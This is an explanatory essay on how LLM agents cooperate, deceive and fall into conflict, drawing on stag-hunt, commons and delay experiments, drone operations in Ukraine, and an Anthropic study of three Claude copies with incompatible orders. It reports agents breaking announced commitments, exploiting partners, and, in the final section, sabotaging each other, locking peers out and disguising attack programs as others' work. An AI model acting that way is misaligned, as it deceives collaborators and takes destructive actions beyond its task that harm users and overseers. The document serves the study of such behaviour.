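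The bound also describes what the best procedure can achieve, and language models may not achieve that on their own. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while other agents tried to prevent agreement. The bound allows for up to seven saboteurs, but with six, the honest agents did not agree in any of the 30 runs. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when a filter discarded the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. The test favoured the filter because the saboteurs had instructions to push towards the extremes. A saboteur that proposed moderate values might get past it.

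Agents can fail in this way even without a saboteur. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave a similar task to groups of agents based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, but only 41.6% of 600 runs without malicious agents ended in valid agreement. Even with saboteurs, the agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad answer. Both studies used small models, so larger ones might do much better.

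### A player that always promises and never cooperates

El Mir and colleagues split their 720 trials evenly across twelve conditions and three line-ups of models, with 20 trials for each combination. The first line-up was Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. In the second, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Llama and DeepSeek, and in the third, GPT-4o replaced only Llama. Each trial lasted five rounds, with a one-word broadcast before the choice in each round. In most conditions, the players could see everything that happened in earlier rounds.

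The deceiver was a simple program that replaced one of the models, always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare, so the study shows how models respond to deception but not how often they deceive. The table gives the percentage of the other agents that hunted stag in each round for the first line-up. It also includes a half-time deceiver, which always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare with 50% probability.

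| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One deceiver | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two deceivers | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One half-time deceiver | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

Nearly all the agents believed the promises in round 1, but with a full-time deceiver more than half had stopped cooperating by round 2. All four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds without a deceiver and in no rounds with one. Under the unanimity rule, a full-time deceiver would have kept group cooperation at zero whatever the other models did. El Mir and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a finding that one deceiver eliminates group cooperation.

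The honest agents that gave up on stag after round 1 chose well. Even an agent that was certain its two honest partners would hunt stag should have joined them only if it saw at least a 30% chance that the deceiver would change its behaviour. But over the whole trial, the three honest agents still hunted stag half of the time, so they averaged 1.5 points a round when they could have had 3 by always hunting hare. In one trial, Qwen saw the deceiver hunt hare four times in a row and still hunted stag in round 5, reasoning that the repeated cooperative words might show growing trust.

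One unreliable member does much less damage when the group can spare it. *Be Careful Who You Trust* tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, in groups of five where a hunt needed only three stag hunters to succeed. A simulator reversed some agents' choices. The other agents saw the reversed choices, which also counted in the game. With one agent affected, 97.2% of hunts succeeded. With four affected, only 12.3% did, but 77.8% would have succeeded on the agents' original choices, so most of the damage came directly from the reversals and not from a loss of trust. The affected agents did not break promises, because their public reports matched their reversed actions. The experiment therefore measures how well a group tolerates a failing member, which is a milder problem than a lying one.

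The half-time deceiver is a better test than the full-time one because the group could still succeed. All four players hunted stag together in 12% of rounds. The deceiver averaged 2.64 points, 11% more than the others' 2.37, but everyone did worse than the 3 points they could have earned by hunting hare. If the three honest agents had hunted stag every time, the hunt would have succeeded in half of the rounds, and they would have averaged 5 points each and the deceiver 6.5. No single agent could have achieved this alone, because the others' behavior meant that an agent hunting stag succeeded only about one time in five, for an average of about 2 points. The deceiver accounts for the fall in the success rate from 100% to 50%, and the further fall to 12% came from honest agents no longer relying on each other.

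### Cooperative and defecting types

Models responded very differently to betrayal. El Mir and colleagues call a model *defection-prone* if, in more than half of its trials, it hunted hare in every round after the first betrayal, and *cooperation-persistent* otherwise. In the first line-up, Mixtral switched permanently to hare in all 13 of its trials and DeepSeek in all 19, compared with 3 of 13 for Llama and 2 of 15 for Qwen. The defection-prone models averaged 2.42 points a round and the cooperation-persistent ones 0.45.

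These payoffs add little to the classification. Since the stag hunt could never succeed, agents scored only by hunting hare, at 3 points each, so the averages only show that the two types hunted hare in about 81% and 15% of rounds. An agent that cooperates once and then hunts hare for the other four rounds gets 12 points, or 2.4 a round.

The types are also less stable than their names suggest. GPT-4o counted as defection-prone in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, but as cooperation-persistent in groups of five and six, where it switched permanently in only 10 of 27. The larger groups also contained different models, so either the group's size or its members could explain the change. In 12 of the 27 four-player trials, GPT-4o hunted hare from the start, before anyone had betrayed it, which the study also counts as a permanent switch. Qwen counts as cooperation-persistent throughout,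 although it switched in 7 of 15 trials in the second line-up, just under the cut-off.

Newer models vary even more from one game to another. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the *signal-action gap*, the difference between what an agent announces and what it does. Groups of five agents wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted, over ten rounds in six games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split the bill and can order a cheap or an expensive meal, but only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% in a game where everyone loses unless one agent volunteers to take a loss.

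Weakest Link resembles the stag hunt, and its low rates of broken promises fit the theory that an agent gains little by breaking a promise when it needs everyone to cooperate. In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, over 90% of those broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. This suggests the agents had not simply changed their minds, although a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

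An agent can break its announcement by cooperating. In the diners' game, Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered expensive meals. A monitor that measured only the signal-action gap would rate the two groups about equally untrustworthy.

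### Telling agents what they cannot see

Cooperation can also break down because agents suspect a deceiver who isn't there. El Mir and colleagues limited whose words each agent could see in groups with no deceiver. In a ring, each agent saw only the words of its two neighbours. In a star, a central agent saw everything and the others saw only the central agent's word. Only some groups' prompts described the arrangement. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

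| Arrangement | Agents told who sees what | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in the ring cooperated perfectly when they did not know they were missing a message and almost never when they knew. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation fails because agents reason about what may be hidden from them, not because they lack the information. They warn that telling agents about the structure of their network could be a security risk.

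But the two columns also differ because the prompts for uninformed agents left out the number of players, which seems to matter on its own. When nothing was hidden and the prompt didn't mention visibility, cooperation was 77% if the agents knew there were four players and 100% if they didn't. An uninformed agent might assume the words it sees come from the whole group. In the ring, it would then think it was in a group of three who had all promised to cooperate.

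The missing number can't explain the whole effect, because the informed agents knew it in all three arrangements and still cooperated far less in the ring than when they could see everything. However, they were also prompted to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, which is close to suggesting an answer. The uninformed agents could not see hidden players' past actions, so they had less chance to notice a defection. An experiment that changed only the sentence about visibility would show how much of the collapse comes from awareness.

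Berdoz and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in their number task. Qwen3-14B groups reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when told that all agents were honest, and in 59.1% when warned that some might be malicious. No agents were malicious in either case. A warning can therefore make agreement less likely when there is no threat, but this doesn't mean that agents are safer without a warning. El Mir and colleagues never placed a deceiver among the uninformed agents, who might have kept trusting a player whose defections they could not see.

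The researchers also placed a deceiver in a star network whose members knew about the restrictions on visibility. Honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time when the deceiver was at the centre, 28% when it was elsewhere, and 24% in the same kind of star with no deceiver. A deceiver away from the centre therefore did no measurable extra damage, although the researchers say that deception and restricted visibility multiply each other's effects.

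### One uncooperative agent and a shared resource

A stag hunt fails as soon as one player defects, while a fishery can survive some overfishing. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, studied this kind of gradual failure in GovSim, the benchmark with a shared lake, pasture or pollution limit. They made one of four agents uncooperative and gave it one of six strategies based on game theory:

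- *Greedy exploitation*: taking more than a fair share.
- *Strategic deception*: promising restraint while planning to defect.
- *Threat*: demanding concessions and threatening harm if the others refuse.
- *Punishment*: harming agents that break the rules or compete, even at a cost to itself.
- *First-mover advantage*: acting early so that the others have to accept what is left.
- *Panic buying*: taking extra for fear that the others will do so first.

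For each uncooperative agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans of up to twelve rounds. It rejected plans that didn't fit the strategy, chose the best-scoring one from the rest and revised it after every round. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average, out of twelve. The last column averages over the six strategies.

| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
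| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperative groups always survived only with the two GPT models, although the paper's summary makes this claim about cooperative groups in general and contrasts them with uncooperative groups that collapse within seven rounds. All-cooperative groups of Llama-3.3-70B sustained the resource for all twelve rounds in only 20% of runs, and Mistral-7B groups never did. An uncooperative agent can't explain much of the collapse in a group that would have collapsed without it.

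The GPT results are therefore the most informative, and suggest that the defector sometimes changed how the others behaved. If each agent takes from the resource once a round, the defector makes a quarter of the decisions. In GPT-4.1-mini groups, 34% of decisions exceeded the sustainable amount, so the other three agents must have made some of those decisions, though they never overused the resource in fully cooperative groups. In GPT-5-mini groups, 17% of decisions exceeded it, and the defector could have made all of those.

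First-mover and greedy agents destroyed the fishery fastest. Agents that used threats or panic buying took longer, and those that used strategic deception took longest. Deception did less damage than open greed in this comparison, probably because a deceiver has to hold back for a while to be believed. The greedy agents' instructions told them to be openly selfish, although the taxonomy describes greed as often hidden behind polite language. The researchers repeated only the threat strategy in all three settings. It cut a combined score for survival, yield, equality and restraint by 80% in the fishery, 85% in the pasture and 84% in the pollution setting.

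Greed didn't necessarily get an agent more fish than cooperation, either. One greedy plan was to take 25 units a round until the fish ran out, for an expected total of 145. Each agent in a fully cooperative GPT group got 120 units over twelve rounds, so the plan beats cooperation only if the lake lasts into the fifth round. The agent followed the plan because it was told to deplete the resource as quickly as possible, and a merely self-interested agent might not do the same.

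The fishery lasted longest under punishment because the punisher cooperates until another agent breaks the rules. In one plan, the punisher would take no more than 8 units a round until another agent exceeded that limit, and then take 40 units in every later round. Because the agents share the fishery, such retaliation also ruins those that kept to the limit.

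## What lost, delayed and altered messages do to coordination

A group of honest agents can still fail if its messages arrive late, arrive changed or don't arrive at all. An adversary can cause this without corrupting any agent, for example by jamming a radio link (drowning the signal in noise). Each kind of damage leaves an agent missing different information, which it has to guess.

| Damage | What the agent no longer knows | What it may wrongly infer | What it may then do |
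|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Whether its partners are still taking part | A partner has deserted | Retaliate or give up the joint plan |
| Short radio range | What distant partners see and which tasks they have taken | Nobody else is handling a task | Duplicate a partner's work |
| Delay | Whether a partner has reacted yet | The partner tolerates defection | Defect again |
| Falsification | Which reports are true | A threat is somewhere else | Go to the wrong place |

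### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose an agent expects a message from its partner every second and believes there is a 5% chance that the partner has deserted. A deserter sends nothing, while a loyal partner's message gets lost 30% of the time. If one message fails to arrive, Bayes' rule puts the probability of desertion at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 15%.

After three missing messages in a row the probability is 66%, and after five it is 96%. It rises because the link drops each message independently, so a long run of missing messages is unlikely if the partner is loyal.

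When a link is jammed, no messages arrive whether the partner is loyal or has deserted, so the probability of desertion stays at 5% however long the silence lasts. An agent that mistakes jamming for ordinary message loss will be almost certain after five seconds that its partner has deserted. If it allows a 10% chance that the link is jammed, its estimate levels off at about 34% instead. The agent's conclusion therefore depends mostly on what it believes about the link, and it can't tell from the silence alone which belief is right.

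An agent that mistakes a dead link for desertion may start a feud with a loyal partner, while one that blames every silence on jamming will miss a real desertion. Asking for an acknowledgement doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because the same link can lose the acknowledgement. The agent needs evidence from outside the link, such as seeing the partner or hearing from a third agent that can still reach it. Messages that arrive don't prove loyalty either, since a deceiver can keep sending promises. El Mir and colleagues found that agents may stop cooperating merely because they know some messages are hidden from them.

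### Delay and the missing retaliation

Delay creates a temporary silence, during which a defector profits. Suppose that a partner's response takes k rounds to arrive instead of one. Under permanent retaliation, a defector then gets T for k rounds before its payoff falls to P, and the condition for cooperation becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, cooperation is sustainable if the response to a defection takes at most six rounds. In theory, longer delays only make cooperation harder.

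*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) found a more complicated pattern. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice every second. Each change took effect and reached the other agent after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The prompt stated the delay and told each agent only to maximise its own reward.

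During the last 20 seconds, mutual cooperation was most common when there was no delay. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. When mutual cooperation fell, exploitation replaced it, with one agent cooperating while the other defected. Mutual defection hardly changed.

One agent, playing with a five-second delay, saw no retaliation from its partner after a defection, though retaliation could still have been on its way. The agent took its absence as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation" and chose to defect.

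Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the U shape to two opposing effects. A delay makes defection more tempting because retaliation comes later, but a long delay also slows the chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation that follow. They reproduced the shape with simple simulated agents that usually played tit-for-tat and otherwise defected with a probability proportional to the delay. This shows that their explanation could work, but it doesn't rule out others.

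The recovery at long delays may be a result of the experiment's design. Agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history. With a 20-second delay, retaliation arrives 20 seconds after the defection that provoked it takes effect, so the agent cannot see both at once. An agent that chooses to defect at the start does not meet retaliation until 40 seconds into a 60-second trial, which leaves no time for a long feud. Longer trials with a longer visible history would show whether slow links really reduce exploitation. The experiment also ran only ten trials per condition and gave every agent the same personality prompt, which made them highly agreeable and quick to return to cooperation.

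### When only some agents hear that the plan has changed

Lost or late messages also matter when all the agents want the same thing, because a team can keep following a plan that its principal has dropped. In *When the Plan Changes*, Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which three agents do relief work under orders that may change partway through, for example from repairs to deliveries. In some scenarios only one agent receives the new order at first. It has to adopt the order and pass it on, and teammates may be disconnected or leave in the meantime.

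An agent that continues with repairs may never have received the new order, or may have received it and carried on anyway. Kim and colleagues constructed three short histories to show how easily an observer can confuse such cases. In each one, the team completed no tasks and one agent acknowledged the order. In the first, the agent that knew about the order continued the old work. In the second, an agent that didn't know about it did so, and in the third, an agent tried to use a forbidden shortcut. A commander who sees only acknowledgements and completed tasks can't tell whether to resend the order or replace the agent.

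Scripted agents finished more scenarios in the time allowed when the first to receive an order relayed it immediately. Under a slower protocol, agents acknowledged the order, adopted it and then relayed it, and they finished 24 of 36 scenarios within 18 time steps. Under a faster protocol, the first recipient sent copies to everyone before doing anything else, the others avoided redundant copies, and the team finished 35. With twice as much time, the slower team finished 34 and the faster team finished all 36, so most of the slower team's failures were due to lack of time. In its remaining two failures, the only informed agent could leave before it had told the others.

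The evidence on language models is much weaker. Kim and colleagues tested only Qwen3-4B, a small model, and teams of three failed all three runs in which the plan never changed, so their failures after a change of plan reveal little about how they handle change. The researchers then gave the model a list of its tasks, removed unhelpful options and paired it with two scripted teammates. It succeeded in one of four new scenarios. It succeeded in all four when a rule also made it finish relaying the order before doing its own work, and in none with a general reminder to coordinate. In one scenario, the agent without the rule sent its first relay a step earlier than the agent with it, but one teammate never received the order.

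Agents in the testbed never have to infer from silence that a teammate has left. A central registry lets an agent take over a teammate's task only if that teammate is inactive, and the registry works even when messages fail. A team under jamming would usually have no such registry.

### Lost orders and cut-off defenders

Ullah and colleagues also damaged the network that linked their four defenders. The table shows how often an intruder got through within 40 seconds when one defender assigned the tasks (commander), when the defenders bid for them in an auction (consensus) and when each chose its own (independent). In all three teams, the network also carried sightings of intruders. Every agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and each figure covers 60 episodes.

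| Network | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| Random message loss | 23% | 17% | 25% |
| Message loss in bursts | 35% | 15% | 32% |
| One defender sends false positions | 37% | 20% | 27% |
| Short radio range | 43% | 13% | 35% |

The consensus team did best in every row, and damage tended to hurt the commander team most, but many of the differences between rows could be chance. When each team is compared with its own result on the undamaged network, only the commander team's rise under short range has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero (1 to 36 percentage points).

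In the short-range condition, radios reached 15 units and the defenders' stations were 11 to 18 units apart, so some messages had to pass through other defenders. The commander team was better connected, with its defenders forming a single network 61% of the time, compared with 14% for the consensus team. But its defenders depended on orders, and 39% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task never arrived. In one episode, a defender with no teammate in range never received the order to chase an approaching intruder. It began the chase only when the loss of the commander put it in command, about a second before the intruder got through.

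A cut-off defender in the consensus team could act on its own bids, which led to some duplicated work. Two or more defenders were committed to the same task in 27% of checks, compared with none on the undamaged network. Yet the team's breach rate did not rise.

These results don't show how the defenders would handle an unexplained silence, because each defender always knew exactly where its teammates were, even when no message could reach them. The intruders had perfect communication among themselves.

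### Why message loss mattered less than authority

Randomly dropping 30% of the exchanges on each link changed no team's breach rate by more than 2 percentage points. The defenders repeated everything they knew ten times a second, while their language models made one decision a second. An exchange succeeded after 1.4 attempts on average, so the loss added only about 0.04 seconds of delay. The chance that a link would drop all ten exchanges between two decisions was 0.3^10, about 6 in a million.

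Burst loss had the same average rate but clustered the failures, so the chance of ten in a row was about 1 in 200. The average burst still lasted only a third of a second, so neither condition resembles jamming that blocks a link for minutes. Short range resembles such jamming more closely because it removes links completely.

Ullah and colleagues then varied the model's *authority*, meaning its control over the bids in the consensus team. At low authority, the model chose among four preset profiles, gave each intruder a low, medium or high priority and named up to three preferred tasks. It could not remove a known intruder from the list of targets. At high authority, it set all twelve weights in the bidding formula and could multiply the value of chasing each intruder by any number from 0 to 2.

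With high authority, breaches rose from 15% to 53%, an increase of 38 points (confidence interval 30 to 45). The model rarely ruled out chasing an intruder, setting only 135 of 6,276 multipliers to zero on the undamaged network with four intruders. But once it had information about one intruder, it typically raised the value of chasing intruders and cut the value of scouting and watching the approaches. Intruders went unseen for 53% of their time in play, compared with 41% at low authority. All four defenders used the same model and could make the same mistake every second, and repeating their messages could not correct it.

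GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, handled the extra authority better than Flash-Lite. On an undamaged network, four intruders got through in 7 of 30 episodes with GPT-6.1 Sol making the decisions, compared with 23 of 30 with Flash-Lite. But Flash-Lite at low authority also allowed only 7 breaches, so giving the stronger model more freedom had no measurable benefit over the fixed formula. The researchers had chosen a mild form of message loss, so the contrast between 2 and 38 points doesn't mean that communication matters less than authority in general.

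### False reports and reversed choices

In the false-report condition, one compromised defender reported an intruder 10 units southwest of its real position, which made the intruder seem farther from the protected region. Teammates kept the report with the most recent observation time and had no way to check it. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes.

The commander team's breach rate rose by 12 points, but the confidence interval includes zero. The misreported intruder was the one that got through in only 7 of 22 breaches, about what chance would produce with two or four intruders. If the false reports caused the rise, they may have done so by drawing defenders away from other intruders. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders got through in only 4 of 60 episodes with false reports. The experimenters never compromised the commander itself, which would presumably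 have done more harm.

An adversary can also deceive agents through what they see. In a smaller test with five episodes per team, Ullah and colleagues gave the models pictures of every object and showed the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the defenders declined to pursue these intruders in about 60% of decisions. A one-sentence warning in the prompt reduced this to 0% in the consensus team and 25% in the commander team, but it did not reliably help Flash-Lite. The warning also made GPT-6.1 Sol more suspicious of real birds. In the consensus team, the share of its answers that ruled out chasing them fell from 100% to 23%.

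When the simulator in *Be Careful Who You Trust* reversed an agent's choice, it also had the same model write a plausible reason for the new choice. Agents that spoke later could read this reason. By the paper's estimate, honest agents were 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if every report they could see was "stag" than if none was. The reports may not have caused this difference, because the same earlier events may have influenced both the reports and the choice. With four of five agents affected, honest agents averaged 1.44 points a round, less than the 2 points guaranteed for hunting hare.

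The harm also depends on whether the errors are systematic. If all five agents choose stag and the hunt needs three, reversing three choices always makes the hunt fail, while replacing them with coin flips makes it fail one time in eight. In a matched comparison across various group sizes, 61% of first-round hunts succeeded with reversed choices and 82% with random ones, but the difference had disappeared by the third round.

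The reversed choices also counted in the game, so these results don't isolate the damage from misleading messages. Isolating it would require another condition, with false reports but unaltered actions, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Groups of drones under jamming

The war in Ukraine is the obvious place to look for these failures outside simulations, since drones and jamming are both common there. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of cargo drones already in use at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

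The ministry says secure communications keep the drones on course under jamming, and reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. This is official evidence that groups of drones operate under jamming, but the ministry is also promoting the technology. The arrangement is more like Ullah and colleagues' commander team than a group of agents that negotiate tasks among themselves.

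Jamming has also encouraged developers to make individual drones less dependent on a radio link. In the Norwegian technology magazine article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reports that pilots still fly the drones manually, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. A drone that can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot does not need to cooperate with other drones.

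Officials are cautious about swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate by themselves. In interviews with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* and blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre said swarms were in a testing phase, and the deputy commander-in-chief said existing projects were not large-scale. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) adds that people often call any large attack by Russian Shahed drones a swarm, so an attack reported as a swarm may not involve any coordination between drones.

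The stronger claims come mainly from manufacturers. The chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, told AFP that its early swarm technology had been in combat since April 2024, with humans choosing the targets. The head of a rival company called swarms "totally overhyped". Swarmer also says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The same article quotes a Ukrainian operator who found another system, Pasika, highly effective against massed assaults, though his first-hand account is only one person's judgement. Pasika's drones fly to an area, communicate by radio and circle until an operator tells them to strike. Ullah and colleagues also cite a 2025 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that small groups of Ukrainian drones decide among themselves which one strikes and when.

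The Straits Times also describes how coordination could break down among Russia's V2U attack drones. The colour of each drone's wings shows its place in a queue. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks the same target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and draw its followers along. As with a missing message, the drone can't tell whether the one ahead has attacked, crashed or flown out of view. Jumping the queue would be miscoordination rather than defection, because the drones all have the same mission. The article describes this as a risk and does not report a specific incident.

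None of these accounts describes defection, and drones that share one mission have little reason to defect. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, partly because the head of the AI centre told AFP that there was much he could not discuss. A drone that broke off contact to preserve itself would also look much like a jammed one to its operator, who might need the drone's internal records to tell the difference.

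## How agents with incompatible orders come to treat each other as enemies

Like an agent whose partner has gone silent, an agent whose finished work keeps disappearing has to guess why. If it guesses that a peer is hostile and acts on the guess, it may give the peer a good reason to fight back.

### The explanation left out

Suppose an agent is rewriting a program on a shared server and finds its changes undone. It considers two explanations. Either a peer is hostile (prior probability 0.1), or nobody is interfering and the loss was an accident (0.9). A hostile peer would undo the work 90% of the time, while accidents do so 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of hostility at

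(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

But the peer might simply have orders that conflict with the agent's own. Such a peer would undo the work as often as a hostile one. If the agent gives this explanation a prior of 0.3 and lowers the prior for an accident to 0.6, the probability of hostility is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.23.

Conflicting orders are now the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.69. The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly in both cases and started with the same prior for hostility, so its error in the first case was to leave out conflicting orders as a possible explanation. Including them lowers the probability of hostility even when their prior is small. With a prior of 0.05 for conflicting orders and 0.85 for an accident, the posterior probability of hostility is 0.51.

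Further losses make the omission worse. If the work disappears a second time, the agent with two explanations becomes 97% sure that its peer is hostile. The agent with three stays at about 25%, however often the work disappears, because hostile peers and peers with conflicting orders undo work equally often. It needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as an explanation from the peer. If a peer with conflicting orders would explain itself 80% of the time, and a hostile peer would fake such an explanation 20% of the time, hearing the explanation lowers the probability of hostility from 25% to about 8%.

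### Defence that looks like attack

The consequences of a wrong guess are a familiar problem in international relations. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explains how states that only want to be safe can still end up in conflict. Many steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the *security dilemma*. Private citizens can usually avoid it by protecting themselves in ways that don't threaten others, such as putting bars on their windows. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis agrees that the fleet was directed against Britain, but he notes that the British often overlooked the threat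 their own navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that knows its own arms are defensive may not realise that they frighten other states. When those states arm out of fear, it may take their reaction as proof of aggression. Jervis gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, which implied that any Soviet objection was a sign of aggressive intent.

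In the *spiral model*, each side responds to the other's defensive steps with more of its own, and both end up with more conflict than their aims require. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of this model.

The same lack of empathy can distort an agent's inferences. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 25% chance that its peer is hostile and a 75% chance that the peer has conflicting orders. It blocks the peer to protect its work, and the peer blocks it in return. A hostile peer would retaliate 90% of the time. A peer with conflicting orders might retaliate 80% of the time, because it was just attacked, so the retaliation should raise the probability of hostility only to 27%. But if the agent thinks its own block was obviously defensive, it may expect a peer that isn't hostile to retaliate only 20% of the time.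 The probability of hostility then rises to 60%, and to 87% after a second retaliation, even though the agent's own actions produced most of this evidence.

Whether suspicion justifies force also depends on what the agent could lose by waiting. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which the sea protected until an aggressor's intentions were clear, with Austria, which was surrounded by strong powers and would already be in grave danger by then. Suppose that attacking a peer that isn't hostile costs an agent 3 points, and that holding back from a hostile one costs L points. If p is the probability of hostility, attacking is the better choice when

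p × L > (1 − p) × 3.

At the value of 0.67 from the first calculation, the agent should attack if L is above 1.5. At 0.23, it should attack only if L is above 10. An agent with a backup that its peers cannot reach loses little by waiting, but an agent that a peer could permanently shut out may have reason to strike first, even if it thinks the peer is probably harmless.

Excessive trust is also dangerous. Jervis argues that British leaders treated Hitler as a statesman with limited grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set the spiral model beside a *deterrence model*. Both models explain wars as the result of policies that a state wrongly expects will make its opponent comply. In the spiral model, the state misjudges a frightened opponent and is too tough on it, while in the deterrence model it misjudges an aggressive opponent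 and is too soft. An agent that ruled out hostility would be easily exploited by a peer that only pretended to have conflicting orders.

### Competition without suspicion

A spiral can occur without misperception. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and distinguishes them from spirals that result from real competition for security.

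AI agents can get into the second kind of conflict without suspecting anyone. In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for service 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. By trying to secure its own place, each agent made the queue worse for the rest, but an agent that asked less often would presumably have gotten even less.

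Agents can avoid the dilemma if they can protect their work without affecting anyone else's. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based game. Agents based on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files and often abandoned their changes when these conflicted. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were added to the game. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

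Separating the agents works for a game because it has many files, but not if each agent has orders to replace the same program with a different version.

### Three copies, one server

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible orders. Each copy worked in the coding tool Claude Code on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a fourth machine held a Python program. One copy had instructions to convert the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At most one of them could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested. It says that behaviour in real-world use inspired the design, but gives no details.

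The agents quickly assumed the others were impeding their work on purpose, whichever model they used. They sabotaged one another while protecting their own versions, and their methods became more aggressive over time. They shut each other out of the system, automated their attacks and disguised the programs involved, sometimes as another agent's work. Disguise makes attacks harder to attribute, so the victim may blame and attack the wrong peer. Much of this began as an attempt to finish an ordinary programming job, unlike the threats that rivals make deliberately in a crisis.

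The agents were right that somebody was undoing their work but wrong about the motive. That mistake doesn't fully explain the conflict, because one Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access even though it suspected they might have legitimate jobs. It noted that revoking access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed the harm against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. The experiment combined a spiral of misperception with a real conflict between the agents' orders, which would have remained even if every agent had understood the others perfectly.

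Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. The last column below is an inference from the incompatible orders.

| Outcome | What happened between the agents | What it could leave the three users with |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | One converted program at most |
| Passivity | All but one refused to continue | One converted program at most |
| Truce | All agreed to a resolution | A decision for a human, or one converted program |
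| Not settled | The fight outlasted the four hours | Probably nothing stable |

Outcomes depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5, the strongest model in the study, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. According to the blog hyrax.dev, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. These figures are second-hand but fit Anthropic's description. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

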